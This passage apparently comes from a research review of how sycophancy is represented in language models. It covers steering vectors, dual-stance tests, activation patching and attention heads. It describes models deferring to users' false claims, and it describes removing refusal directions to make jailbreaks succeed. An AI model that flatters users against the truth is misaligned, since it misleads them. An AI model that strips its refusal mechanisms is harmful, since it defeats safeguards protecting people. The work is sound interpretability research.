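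Other results are harder to explain on the persona view. Two more critical roles, Scientist and Contrarian, reduced sycophancy in both models, but in Qwen only when Kelkar and colleagues steered away from the role. Steering away from Contrarian should make a model defer more. In Gemma, the Judge vector is closer to Peacekeeper (0.65) than to either of the other critical roles, yet Judge reduced sycophancy and Peacekeeper hardly changed it. A role's name seems to be a poor predictor of its vector's effect.

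A role can also change a model's manner without changing its answer. In one example, a user writing as John Locke defends empiricism. Without steering, Gemma calls it an honour to talk to him and agrees with him. With the Skeptic vector added, it says that it must "respectfully disagree" with his complete dismissal of innate knowledge. Gemma gives the same multiple-choice answer to the question in both cases.

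According to the earlier abstract, sycophancy is "better understood as a persona-level property" than as a single steerable direction. The data support only the narrower claim in the current paper, that role vectors can reduce sycophancy and differ geometrically from the CAA vector.

### What separate directions can show

Sycophancy could have gates even if several directions affect it, because each kind of sycophantic behaviour could have its own. Refusal may work this way. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 9B has one direction for refusing harmful requests and another, at an angle of 75 degrees, for refusals that concern the model itself. Removing either direction selectively reduces its own kind of refusal. These look like two gates, and the single refusal direction found earlier may combine them. Sycophancy could likewise have one gate for flattery and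 another for yielding on facts. Evidence of separate behaviours therefore counts only against a single gate for everything people call sycophantic.

Separate vectors may also affect the same later computation. Suppose a later layer adds the two coordinates of an activation, with weights w = (1, 1), to get a score that determines whether the model defers. Adding either (2, 0) or (0, 2) to the activation raises the score by 2, even though the two vectors are at right angles. Adding their difference, (−2, 2), doesn't change the score.

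Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, generalise this. For small changes, the output of a model steered with v is approximately

output ≈ unsteered output + αJv

where J is a matrix that describes how each output responds to each part of the activation. If some vector n has no effect, so that Jn = 0, then v and v + n give the same output. Wherever such an n exists, infinitely many different vectors will have the same effect as v, and behaviour alone can't reveal which one the model uses.

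They also compared vectors from two extraction methods in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. For agreeableness, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.33 in Llama and 0.24 in Qwen, and the steered replies scored almost the same. These experiments are less convincing than the algebra. Two sentiment vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 also produced similar scores. This could mean that they act through the same variable, but we would also see similar scores if neither vector had much effect.

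So the role vectors that Kelkar and colleagues used could be nearly independent of the CAA vector at the layer where they steered and still converge with it later. In Gemma, at least, a small overlap with the CAA vector can't explain their effect. The CAA vector points towards sycophancy, and its cosines with the critical roles are zero or positive, so any shared component should have made the model slightly more sycophantic. The roles must work through something else at that layer, though it could still feed into the variable that CAA changes.

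To test whether the role affects sycophancy through a deference variable, a researcher could steer with the Skeptic vector in the middle layers and hold a candidate variable in a later layer at its unsteered value. If sycophancy still fell, the role would have an effect that doesn't depend on that variable. If the effect disappeared, the role would be acting through it.

Interventions can also be combined. Wollschläger and colleagues removed several independent refusal directions at once from Gemma 2 2B, and each additional one made jailbreaks more successful. Removing four or more worked better than removing the usual difference-in-means direction. Removing difference-in-means directions taken from several layers gave no such improvement, as one would expect if they all captured the same thing. Kelkar and colleagues steered with one vector at a time, so it isn't known whether combining a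 role vector with CAA works better than CAA alone.

The persona view is also compatible with a gate, since a character might determine how much the model defers by setting a single variable. Shah and colleagues would then have measured what sets the variable, and CAA would change it directly. The two views differ over what else should change. If a vector changes the whole character, tone, opinions and perhaps refusals should change along with deference, whereas changing only a gate should leave them as they were. Tang and colleagues found that refusals changed after preventative steering, which favours the broader effect, at least for persona vectors.

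Jain and colleagues show that characters can be easy to tell apart in a model's activations even when the mechanisms behind them largely overlap. A simple classifier separated their three characters perfectly from layer 14 onwards. This is unsurprising because the system prompts spell out the differences, but accuracy was still 96.7% when only the situation suggested the motive. Adding a few directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the shift towards approval-seeking, 86% of the shift towards warmth and 40% of the shift towards conflict avoidance. Projecting the same directions out of a run that already had the character changed the next-token predictions less than 7% as much as removing the layer's entire activation. The three characters also shared their strongest direction and most of their attention heads. Of 96 heads tested, 26 mattered more for warmth than for the other two characters,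 and none was specific to approval-seeking or conflict avoidance.

By the standard set by refusal, directions like these are sufficient but not necessary. Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues also found that adding a sycophancy vector worked but subtracting it didn't. Baez and colleagues had much more success with subtraction. Llama gave in to 34% of factual and 44% of opinion pushback in their full set of prompts, and subtracting a separate vector for each type lowered the rates to 9% and 7% on the test sample. But every factual claim in their data was false, so a model that had only become more likely to contradict people would have done just as well.

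## Does a sycophancy vector change deference or agreement in general?

A steering vector that reduces agreement with false claims may have weakened the user's influence on the answer, or it may just have made the model more likely to disagree in general. Distinguishing these effects requires also testing the model on prompts where the user is right.

Steering a chatbot to stop endorsing the claim that vaccines cause autism could also make it deny that vaccines are safe. Buchan points out that evaluations of sycophancy steering don't usually check for this side effect.

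### Putting both sides to the model

Buchan's dual-stance evaluation presents each topic in separate conversations with users who take opposite sides. For example, one user thinks the Earth is flat and another thinks it is round. He wrote 50 statements on 25 topics, covering matters of taste, opinions on which training may have given the model a preference, common misconceptions and settled facts. In each prompt, he told Llama-3-8B that it was a friend in a casual conversation, stated the user's view and asked for a YES or NO with an explanation. He ran each statement 20 times, and the runs differed only because of random sampling.

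Testing the second stance helps distinguish sycophancy from preference. The unsteered model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but agreed with the reverse only 16% of the time, so it seems to prefer books. A one-sided test would count the first result as sycophancy. On seven topics, the model agreed with each side more than 60% of the time, which Buchan classes as sycophantic. Six are matters of preference, such as tea or coffee, and the seventh is whether sugar is as addictive as hard drugs. The model almost never agreed with false versions of settled facts.

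To build the vector, he took the average activation before replies that disagreed with the user and subtracted the average before replies that agreed. He read both at layer 8, at the last token of the prompt, and added the vector at a strength of 2.

The results should distinguish his three hypotheses: steering reduces only deference, it reduces all agreement equally, or it reduces deference and other agreement by different amounts, which he calls "non-specific but structured".

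| Kind of topic | Example of the two stances | Change in agreement with each stance |
|---|---|---|
| Matters of taste | Cats are better pets / dogs are better pets | −92% / −75% |
| Opinions with a likely trained preference | Remote work is better / office work is better | −65% / −25% |
| Common misconceptions | We use 10% of our brains / we use most of our brains | −24% / −20% |
| Settled facts | The Earth is flat / the Earth is round | still near zero / −20% |

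The last row is strong evidence that the vector does not act only on deference. Steering made the model less likely to agree that the Earth is round and that the moon landing was real. An experiment that tested only the false side of each fact would have missed this, because the model rarely agreed with the false side even without steering.

### Equal pushes and unequal falls

Buchan also compared two groups of statements that started from similar rates of agreement. Agreement on the seven sycophantic topics fell from 93% to roughly 10%, a relative drop of 89%. Agreement with true claims fell from 96% to roughly 82%, a relative drop of 14%. (The 96% matches the average for five of the six settled facts and seems to leave out the claim that humans and dinosaurs did not live at the same time, with which the unsteered model agreed only 55% of the time.) The two relative drops differed by 75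 points with the real vector, but by only 7 with a random direction, which was tested on some of the statements.

He concludes that the vector doesn't push disagreement uniformly, since agreement fell much more on the sycophantic topics, from a similar starting rate. This result rules out an equal fall in the rate of agreement, but the same push could still have caused both falls. The model can agree with two statements at similar rates but favour YES much more strongly for one of them. We can measure how strongly it favours YES by the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of YES. Suppose the vector lowers the log-odds by 5 for every statement.

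| Statement | Log-odds before | Agreement before | Log-odds after | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly favoured YES | 3 | 95% | −2 | 12% |
| Strongly favoured YES | 7 | 99.9% | 2 | 88% |

These made-up numbers are close to the observed ones, even though the push is the same in both rows. Twenty trials per statement can't reliably distinguish 95% from 99.9%, so we can't tell from the matched baselines whether the model favoured the two kinds of answer equally. The simplest remedy would be to compare the log-odds of YES and NO before and after steering.

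Buchan comes close to this explanation. As a measure of sycophancy on each topic, he used the lower of the model's rates of agreement with the two opposing sides. This predicted the effect of steering with a correlation of 0.88, and the same formula reached 0.84 on 12 new topics. Zoos were an exception, because the model tended to agree both that they are ethical and that they are unethical, yet steering reduced its agreement by only 24% instead of the predicted 72%. Buchan notes that agreeing with both sides may reflect shallow agreement rather than sycophancy. Part of the correlation may also be automatic, because the model has less agreement to lose on topics where it already rejects one side.

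### What happens without the friendly prompt

Most of the sycophancy in this experiment came from the prompt. Buchan repeated part of it with a neutral prompt and with one that cast the model as an expert giving an honest assessment. He applied the vector from the casual prompt at half the earlier strength and tested three matters of taste and three settled facts.

| Prompt | Agreement on matters of taste | Agreement with true claims |
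|---|---|---|
| Casual friend | 93% → 41% | 100% → 97% |
| Neutral | 5% → 0% | 100% → 70% |
| Expert | 2% → 2% | 100% → 93% |

With the neutral prompt, the model had almost no sycophancy for the vector to remove, and steering reduced its agreement with true claims by nearly a third. The vector may therefore do the most damage in conversations where it isn't needed, which is a reason not to leave it on all the time.

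The sample is very small, though. The fall to 70% amounts to nine replies out of 30, and those 30 cover only three claims. Ten replies about the shape of the Earth are much weaker evidence than replies about ten different facts. Aamir and Bin Adil criticise earlier steering studies of sycophancy for not grouping repeated answers to the same question in their statistics, and the criticism applies here too.

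Buchan suggests that the casual setting partly protects agreement with true claims. Another explanation is that the friendly prompt raises the log-odds of YES equally for every statement, so true claims start further from the point at which the answer flips. The expert prompt's results fit this explanation less well, because the model was just as unwilling to agree on matters of taste but lost only two of 30 true answers. The model may have favoured true claims more strongly when cast as an expert, but Buchan didn't measure that.

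### Whether the model separates the two kinds of agreement

Buchan argues that the model represents sycophantic agreement separately from other agreement. If it didn't, the vector might fail to target sycophancy. He measured how much the main directions of variation in the activations overlapped between the two kinds of agreement, on a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical). The overlap was 0.15, compared with 0.32 when he divided the same activations at random.

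He then measured how much of the steering vector lay within each set. The five main directions for sycophantic agreement captured 28% of it, and the five for agreement with true claims captured 32%. The shares were even closer with ten or twenty directions, and their ratio ranged from 0.90 to 0.97 overall. He argues that the two kinds of agreement are distinct in the activations, but that steering with this vector can't target one alone because the vector lies about equally in both sets.

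The equal shares fit the behavioural results, but they don't show that the model has a separate representation of sycophantic agreement. The sycophantic examples are mostly about pets, drinks and seasons, while the factual ones are about vaccines, evolution and the moon landing. Activations would vary along different directions for these subjects even if the model represented agreement the same way in both sets. Random divisions mix the subjects, so they don't control for this difference.

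There are also fewer distinct data points than trials. He read the activations before the reply began, and random sampling affects only the reply, so repeated trials of one prompt should give the same activation. The 54 activations for agreement with true claims therefore probably include only six distinct ones, too few to define ten or twenty directions of variation.

Buchan offers two reasons why the vector might not separate sycophancy from agreement with true claims, even if the model does. First, a few attention heads may carry the distinction, and the rest of the residual stream may obscure it once their output is added. Steering those heads should then reduce sycophancy without reducing agreement with true claims. Second, the two kinds of agreement may diverge only as the model writes its reply, in which case steering heads at a single layer should fail too. Genadi and colleagues reduced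 capitulation by steering heads, but their users only expressed doubt and never stated a true claim, so their results don't show which explanation is correct.

One independent researcher conducted the study, mainly on a version of Llama-3-8B compressed to 4-bit precision. In Mistral 7B, the same method reduced sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too small an effect for a useful test of specificity. Buchan says the main findings are a case study until others replicate them. The loss of true agreement is the best-supported finding because it appeared in both experiments and does not depend on a theory about activations.

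### How the choice of examples shapes the vector

A toy example shows why this vector was likely to affect true claims. Let the first coordinate of an activation represent yes or no, and the second represent deference to the user:

- sycophantic agreement is (1, 1)
- genuine agreement is (1, 0)
- correct disagreement is (−1, 0)

A difference-in-means vector depends on which replies are in each group. Three ways of grouping the replies can be compared by scaling each vector so that subtracting it removes one unit of deference, and then applying it to genuine agreement. All groups have equal numbers of each kind of reply.

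| Contrast | Vector | Genuine agreement after steering |
|---|---|---|
| All agreement minus disagreement | (1, 0.5) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0.5) | (1, 0) − (4, 1) = (−3, −1), a clear no |
| Sycophantic agreement minus all other replies | (1, 1) − (0, 0) = (1, 1) | (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1), undecided |
| Sycophantic agreement minus genuine agreement | (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1) | (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1), still a yes |

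A vector computed by comparing all agreement with disagreement mostly represents agreement in general. The agreeing examples include genuine agreement, which weakens the vector's deference component but not its agreement component. Comparing sycophantic agreement with all other replies gives a vector that interferes less with responses to true claims, because some of the other replies also agree. Only comparing sycophantic agreement with genuine agreement gives a vector that leaves those responses unchanged.

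Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues used another common method, which pairs a reply that endorses a false claim with one that corrects it. In the toy example, this gives (1, 1) − (−1, 0) = (2, 1). Subtracting that vector from genuine agreement gives (−1, −1), which is a no. Matching the replies by topic removes differences in subject matter, but they still differ in whether they say yes or no.

The vector that spares true claims may fail to change a sycophantic answer. Subtracting (0, 1) from sycophantic agreement gives (1, 0), which has no deference left but is still a "yes". If the model has already turned deference into an answer by that layer, removing the deference won't change the answer. A vector that pushes towards "no" would still change it at that layer, so it would look better in a test with only false claims.

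In datasets where sycophancy means endorsing a false claim, sycophantic and genuine agreement also differ in whether the reply is true, so a vector computed from their difference would mix deference with falsehood. Matters of taste avoid this problem because neither side is false, but they provide no true claims for comparison.

### Why two studies seem to disagree

Buchan's result appears to contradict Vennemeyer and colleagues, who reported that they could steer sycophantic and genuine agreement separately. Neither study reproduced the other's vector, so the following explanation is an inference from the two studies' methods.

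Buchan contrasted every kind of agreement with disagreement, while Vennemeyer and colleagues contrasted sycophantic agreement with all other replies, including genuine agreement, disagreement with true claims and disagreement with false claims. In the toy example, disagreement with a true claim is also (−1, 0), so the other replies average (−1/3, 0) and the vector becomes (4/3, 1). Per unit of deference, this vector has a third as much of the yes-or-no component as Buchan's, so we would expect it to do less harm to true claims.

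The sycophancy vector should still do some harm, but Vennemeyer and colleagues couldn't have detected any in their main experiments because they added the vector when genuine agreement was already at its maximum. Buchan steered in the opposite direction, starting from a point where agreement with true claims could fall substantially.

When Vennemeyer and colleagues subtracted the vector on the harder TruthfulQA questions, sycophantic agreement fell by 4.5 percentage points and genuine agreement by 0.2. Relative to their starting values, these falls are 9% and about 3%, a ratio of roughly three to one. Buchan's falls of 89% and 14% have a ratio of about six to one, so Vennemeyer's vector was less selective on this measure, even though that study claims separate control. The comparison is rough because Vennemeyer's fall in genuine agreement amounts to about five replies out of 2,451, but it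 doesn't support a sharp conflict between the studies.

They also took their vectors from different points in the text. Buchan used the last token before the reply, so his vector contrasts prompts that tend to lead to a no with prompts that tend to lead to a yes. Vennemeyer and colleagues used the end of the finished reply, where the model has already processed its own answer. In Llama 3.3 70B, their average AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.62 when they measured the signal two tokens earlier. A vector that captures what the model has just said may differ considerably from one that captures what it is about to say.

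The choice of layer may also matter. Buchan steered at layer 8, perhaps before his model had separated the two kinds of agreement, whereas Vennemeyer and colleagues' steering became effective at around layer 20 in Qwen3-30B. But choosing a later layer evidently isn't enough, because Buchan also found a loss of true agreement when he steered at layer 16, and steering at layer 24 had almost no effect.

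The choice of model explains less. Vennemeyer and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of Buchan's model. In 41% of its layers, adding the sycophantic agreement vector changed sycophantic agreement by at least 3 points and at least three times as much as it changed any other measured behavior. These figures have the same ceiling problem, but they provide no evidence that small Llama models are unusually hard to steer selectively.

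The biggest difference between the two studies may be how they define sycophancy. Vennemeyer and colleagues define it as endorsing a claim that the model can identify as false. Buchan's model almost never did this on settled facts, and his sycophantic topics are nearly all matters of taste. His experiment therefore shows that making a model less agreeable about cats and coffee can also make it somewhat less likely to agree about facts. It provides little evidence on whether one could stop a model from endorsing known falsehoods without that side effect. Testing this would require building both vectors in one model, subtracting each at the same layers, and measuring the effects on true and false claims that the unsteered model often agrees with.

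### Overlap with the refusal direction

If sycophancy vectors make a model more likely to say yes in general, they might affect other situations in which it can say no, including refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested contrastive activation addition vectors for nine behaviours in six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The behaviours included sycophancy, openness and hallucination, but not refusal. Steering towards them still changed how often the models refused harmful requests.

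The higher a vector's cosine similarity to the model's refusal direction, the more it strengthened refusal, and vectors that pointed away from that direction weakened it. In the main test, this relationship was strong in every model except the smallest, although there were only nine vectors per model. The sycophancy vector pointed away from refusal, so adding it generally made models more compliant with harmful requests, and subtracting it had roughly the opposite effect.

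This might account for some of the agreement that Buchan's model lost. His vector points towards disagreement, so it may also point partly towards refusal. He calls this possibility "refusal leakage" but didn't test it. Li and colleagues found that steering could change refusals of harmless requests in the direction expected from the overlap, but they tested this with vectors for two other behaviours, not sycophancy.

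Before steering, they also removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction. Refusal then changed less, but most of the effect remained. They suggest that refusal may depend on more than one direction, or that later layers may restore the part they removed. They measured only the effect on refusal, so we don't know whether the modified sycophancy vector still changed sycophancy. If it did, a developer could use this method to steer sycophancy with fewer safety side effects.

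Steering refusal also seems to affect sycophancy. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to suppress refusal, reduce hallucination or reduce bias, then measured the effects on 18 datasets, one of which tests sycophancy. Suppressing refusal made the models more sycophantic, which was among the most consistent side effects they found. They never steered sycophancy itself, so the benchmark doesn't measure the side effects of a sycophancy vector.

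For the overall size of the side effects, they used the root mean square of the changes on datasets outside the steered category:

entanglement = √[average of (score with steering − score without steering)²]

Squaring the changes stops improvements from cancelling out losses. Social behaviours, including sycophancy, were among the most affected whatever the target, while scores on reasoning tests changed by less than 2%. A steering vector can therefore change how a model treats users while barely changing its test scores, so checking MMLU can't establish that the vector affects only its target.

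The sycophancy scores are less reliable. GPT-4o judged whether each reply showed even slight dishonesty in reinforcing a user's existing views, and Siu and colleagues advise readers to treat such scores as trends rather than precise measurements. The test also has no matching cases in which the user is right. Suppressing refusal may have made the models more willing to go along with any request or opinion, which would raise their sycophancy scores without changing anything specific to deference.

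Refusal and sycophancy could both depend partly on a general readiness to go along with the user. That would explain why adding a sycophancy vector weakens refusal and suppressing refusal increases sycophancy. Even then, the two would not be exact opposites, because their vectors overlap only partly.

### Whether refusal vectors have faced the same test

Buchan cites refusal, which is supposed to be the clear case, as a behaviour with a specific direction. But the standard refusal vector is held to an easier test than a sycophancy vector. It has to control all refusal, warranted or not, while a sycophancy vector has to reduce unwarranted agreement and preserve warranted agreement. The equivalent test for refusal would be to stop a model from refusing harmless requests that only sound dangerous, without making it answer harmful ones.

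The refusal vector that Arditi and colleagues found wouldn't pass the dual-stance test, because removing it suppresses warranted refusals and adding it produces unwarranted ones. Siu and colleagues didn't include adding the vector in their benchmark because it makes models refuse everything. A sycophancy vector that switched all agreement on and off would be as powerful as the refusal vector and, by the same test, as unspecific.

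Some researchers have tried to build narrower refusal vectors. *AlphaSteer* (2025) describes methods that treat the usual vector as a mixture of directions and subtract the parts linked to false refusals, but it calls these methods largely heuristic. *ALTSTEER* (2026) builds its refusal vector by comparing harmful requests that the model refuses with harmful requests that it answers, so that the harmfulness of the request contributes less to the vector. Comparing sycophantic agreement with genuine agreement follows the same logic, since the model agrees with the user in both cases.

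Even refusal steering may be less general than it first seemed. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between refusals that come from safety training and refusals in other contexts. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, steering with up to five dimensions did not fully capture refusal in those other contexts. A single refusal direction may work so well partly because the usual tests use overtly harmful requests.

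Researchers have tested refusal more strictly than sycophancy in one respect. Zhao and colleagues checked that steering along the refusal direction left the model's assessment of harm unchanged. The corresponding test for sycophancy would be to add the vector when a user makes a false claim, then ask the model in neutral terms whether the claim is true.

But refusal studies have mostly used TruthfulQA to look for side effects on knowledge, as Siu and colleagues point out, rather than prompts in which users state true and false claims. Arditi and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction slightly lowered TruthfulQA scores, and suppressing refusal increased sycophancy in the later benchmark. Both results give some reason to expect that a model without its refusal direction would agree more readily with false claims. Running Buchan's 50 statements on such a model would be an easy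 way to test this.

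## Where and when a model settles on agreeing with the user

Steering shows what an added vector can change, but not where the model itself settles on agreeing with the user. If a gate controls sycophancy, the model should set it at an identifiable layer and token position before writing its answer. Refusal meets this requirement, since Arditi and colleagues took their refusal vectors from the template tokens between the request and the reply. For sycophancy, researchers have found an early trace of the user's opinion, but they have had much more trouble finding an early sign that the model will agree with it.

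### Looking inside an unfinished computation

The logit lens shows which answer the model would give if it stopped at an intermediate layer, by converting the residual stream there directly into token probabilities. Activation patching can also show what causes the answer, by copying an activation from one run into another. If the second run then gives the first run's answer, the copied activation carried the information that made the two answers differ.

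Suppose the right answer to a question is (D), helium, but the user believes it is (B), hydrogen. In this toy example, the activation at the last token has three numbers. The model's output stage uses the first as the score for B and the second as the score for D, and does not use the third.

| | No opinion | User favours B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation after layer 12 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Logit lens at layer 12 | B 50%, D 50% | B 50%, D 50% |
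| Activation after layer 17 | (1, 4, 0) | (4, 1, 2) |
| Logit lens at layer 17 | B 5%, D 95% | B 95%, D 5% |

At layer 12 the lens shows no difference between the runs, because it can't read the third number. But if we copy (0, 0, 0) into the second run at that layer, the later layers no longer receive the opinion, and the model answers D. Patching can therefore detect a signal that the lens misses.

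### The opinion arrives before the answer

Chen and colleagues used both methods on three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They took four-option science and medicine questions from MMLU and wrote three versions of each prompt:

- The *plain* prompt asks the question and gives no opinion.
- The *opinion* prompt adds a wrong belief, such as "I believe the answer is (B)."
- The *label-swapped* prompt gives no opinion but exchanges the letters on two options, so that helium becomes (B) and hydrogen becomes (D).

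The prompts end with the start of the model's reply, "I believe the answer is (", so the next token is the answer's letter. In the opinion run, the model switches from D to B because it defers to the user. In the label-swapped run, it also switches to B, but this is correct because helium is now labeled B. Comparing the two runs separates how the model processes an opinion from how it ordinarily answers a question.

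They copied the last token's residual stream from the plain run into each of the other runs, one layer at a time. With Δ for the logit of the original letter minus the logit of the new one, they measured

recovery = (Δ after patching − Δ before patching) / (Δ in the plain run − Δ before patching)

If Δ is 6 in the plain run and −2 in the opinion run, and patching raises it to 2, the recovery is (2 + 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5.

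In Llama 3.1 8B, patching into the label-swapped run had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17, so the last token evidently held little information about the answer before layer 17. The lens also gave the correct answer a probability of only 0.23 at layer 16, close to the 0.25 expected by chance. In the opinion run, however, recovery began to rise at around layer 12, so the last token already held some information about the user's opinion several layers before the model retrieved an answer. Chen and colleagues call these steps opinion registration and answer retrieval. Retrieval began after layer 17 in Mistral 7B and after layer 27 in Gemma 2 9B, which has more layers.

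### The heads that carry the opinion

Chen and colleagues then patched individual attention heads. Late heads that mattered in the opinion run also tended to matter in the label-swapped run (the effects correlated at 0.85), so they probably retrieve answers whatever the reason for the switch. Some early heads mattered only when the user had given an opinion. Probes on these heads' outputs could read the user's answer but read the correct answer poorly. Probes on the late heads could read whichever answer the model went on to give.

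| Model | Deferring answers left after patching the opinion heads | Ablating one head: largest gain in accuracy under a wrong opinion | Ablating one head: largest loss of accuracy without an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.5% (4 heads) | 44 points | 6 points |
| Mistral 7B | 18.6% (10 heads) | 16.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 23.0% (10 heads), 13.1% (20 heads) | 17.8 points | 5.3 points |

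The share of deferring answers starts at 100% because Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which the model deferred. Patching replaces the head's output with its output from the plain run, which removes the effect of the opinion but preserves the head's other functions. Ablation sets the whole output to zero, which is cruder but closer to what a developer could do without a second prompt. Ablating a small set of heads together removed most of the sycophancy in Llama and reduced accuracy on plain prompts only slightly. In Mistral and Gemma, the signal was spread over more heads. The researchers chose the order of ablation using the same accuracies they report, so the results probably look slightly better than they should.

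The opinion heads are easy to locate and act before the answer, but they don't work like an on-off switch. Chen and colleagues copied head outputs from one trivia question into an unrelated one. Copying a late head's output made the first question's wrong answer much more likely, while copying an opinion head's output had about a fifth of that effect. They conclude that an opinion head mostly carries a reference to something in its own prompt, roughly "the answer the user named", which later layers must look up. Unlike a switch's setting, this reference has to differ from one opinion to the next. Ablating the opinion heads may therefore be more like deleting the user's remark than like reducing the model's tendency to agree with users.

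Ignoring the user's remark could be an advantage, because the model would still give the correct answers it gives without the remark. Buchan's vector, by contrast, pushed the model towards disagreement and damaged its agreement with true claims. But a model that ignored the remark would also ignore users who were right about questions it would otherwise get wrong. Every user opinion in these experiments was wrong, so they don't show how much harm this would do.

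The selection of questions also limits what we can learn about deference from the heads. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly on its own, and on which it still chose the right option after they swapped the options' letters or texts. In Llama, at least one of three wrong opinions then changed the answer on 32.8% of the questions. The analysis used only those questions, each with the opinion that had the strongest effect. The same heads might carry the opinion just as strongly when the model keeps its correct answer.

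### Named answers and bare doubt

The opinion heads were largely the same when the questions had no multiple-choice letters. On free-form questions from TriviaQA, a general trivia dataset, eight of Llama's ten strongest early heads were the same as on MMLU. Eight of ten were also the same when the user proposed the wrong answer in a second turn, and when the user described it without using any of its words. For example, instead of naming hydrogen, the user said they believed the answer was "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars." A head that only copied earlier text would not help the model get from that description to "hydrogen."

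When the user objected without proposing another answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"), only four of the top ten heads were the same as when the user named one, and the correlation between the heads' effects fell to 0.27. Some heads that had reduced deference to a named answer now increased deference to the objection. Probes could read the correct answer from several of these heads after the objection, and Chen and colleagues infer that the heads suppress it. But the model's first answer was always correct in this experiment, so the heads may instead track whatever the model said before. A test with wrong first answers would distinguish these explanations.

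Mistral also used largely different attention heads when the user only expressed doubt. Gemma gave in on only 0.8% of the questions it could answer correctly, which left 12 examples, too few to analyse. Mistral gave in on 10.7% and Llama on 38.6%.

Models also differ in which kind of pressure works best on them. Aamir and Bin Adil found that in their Qwen model, bare doubt overturned 49.7% of correct answers and an emotional appeal ("That answer really upsets me") overturned 37.7%. In their Llama model, the emotional appeal worked better, overturning 52.4% compared with 37.8% for bare doubt. Both differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The position of a claim also matters. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that moving an authority's wrong claim from the start of the prompt to the end, without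 rewording it, increased sycophancy in all five models tested, by up to 9.9 points.

This is evidence against a single early gate for every kind of pressure. The different routes could still meet later, when the model retrieves its answer.

### What happens to the correct answer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, had already located the shift towards agreeing with the user in the later layers. They put "I believe the right answer is..." before MMLU questions and always named a wrong option. Seven models with roughly 7 billion parameters each chose that option 63.7% of the time on average. Some of these choices reflect ignorance rather than deference, because the questions included ones the models couldn't answer without the prompt either.

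At each layer, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to get a score for each option:

score(x) = (logit of x − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit)

In Wang and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B, runs with and without an opinion in the prompt separated at around layers 16 to 19, which is about where answer retrieval starts in the later study. With an opinion in the prompt, the model never developed a strong preference for the correct answer. Wang and colleagues describe the opinion as overriding what the model has learned, but there may have been no settled answer to override. The results better fit Chen and colleagues' account, in which the model retrieves the wrong option from the start.

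Wang and colleagues also argue that sycophancy has two stages, because a second measure, the divergence between the lens's full predictions with and without the opinion, rises later than the score. But the two measures may reflect one process on different scales. If the logits for A to D are 2.00, 2.02, 1.98 and 2.00, option B scores 1 and option C scores 0, although every option has a probability within about half a percentage point of 25%. The score magnifies a tiny early lead, while the divergence stays small until the lead is large.

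Their patching experiment gives little evidence about when the model settles on agreeing. They patched Llama at layer 32, its last, where they say the divergence peaks, although elsewhere they put the peak at around layer 23. Copying in the activation from the plain run reduced sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse swap induced it. But the last layer's activation almost completely determines the answer, so swapping it would change the answer no matter which layer the decision was made in.

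Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, make the stronger claim that a late layer actively erases the correct answer. They tested three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on medical questions, and report that the erasure is more thorough when the source of a wrong hint has more authority. If so, deference changes the model's knowledge as well as its reply, and a sycophancy gate would fail the test that requires knowledge to stay intact.

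The two studies also disagree about authority. Wang and colleagues found that a user's claimed expertise changed sycophancy by at most 4.4% in any model, and concluded that models don't represent claimed expertise. They based that conclusion partly on activations at the last layer, which would probably not retain a detail that had no effect on the answer. Both studies include Llama 3.1 8B, so the disagreement probably comes from the questions or how the prompts present the expert.

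Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence in *How LLMs Are Persuaded* that the correct answer survives elsewhere in the model. Before each question, they put either a short persuasive passage for a wrong option or a neutral sentence, and compared the results. In Llama 3, the largest effect came from a single layer-17 attention head, which copies whichever option it attends to. Replacing only this head's attention pattern with the one from the neutral run increased the probability of the correct answer by 42 points on average, compared with 47 for replacing its whole output.

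A single number at each option's tokens largely determines where the head looks:

routing score of an option = u · (activation at that option's tokens)

Here u is a direction the researchers fitted, and the head attends most to the option with the highest score. Earlier heads attend to keywords in the persuasive passage and change the scores. For example, if the correct option scores 3 and the wrong one scores 1, a passage that raises the wrong one to 5 makes the head attend most to the wrong option.

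Probes could still distinguish the correct option's tokens from the promoted option's, although they may have partly detected which option the passage promoted. Adjusting the heads' attention with two such features increased accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 points in four models and left about 95% of the answers to neutral prompts unchanged. Reversing the adjustment lowered accuracy by 31 to 42 points.

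The routing score is the closest thing found so far to a low-dimensional control that works in both directions. But raising it for any option makes the model choose that option, whoever supports it, so it is part of how these models answer multiple-choice questions, not a control for deference. Sun, Kong and colleagues leave open whether the same circuit operates in free-form replies.

### What chat training adds

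The attention heads that carry an opinion exist before chat training. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the user's belief with the statement "The answer is (B)." Seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late heads were the same in both versions. The late heads had almost identical average effects (0.117 in the base model and 0.118 in the chat model). But the chat model's ten strongest early heads had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. Chat training seems to have left retrieval unchanged and increased the weight the model gives to a stated answer.

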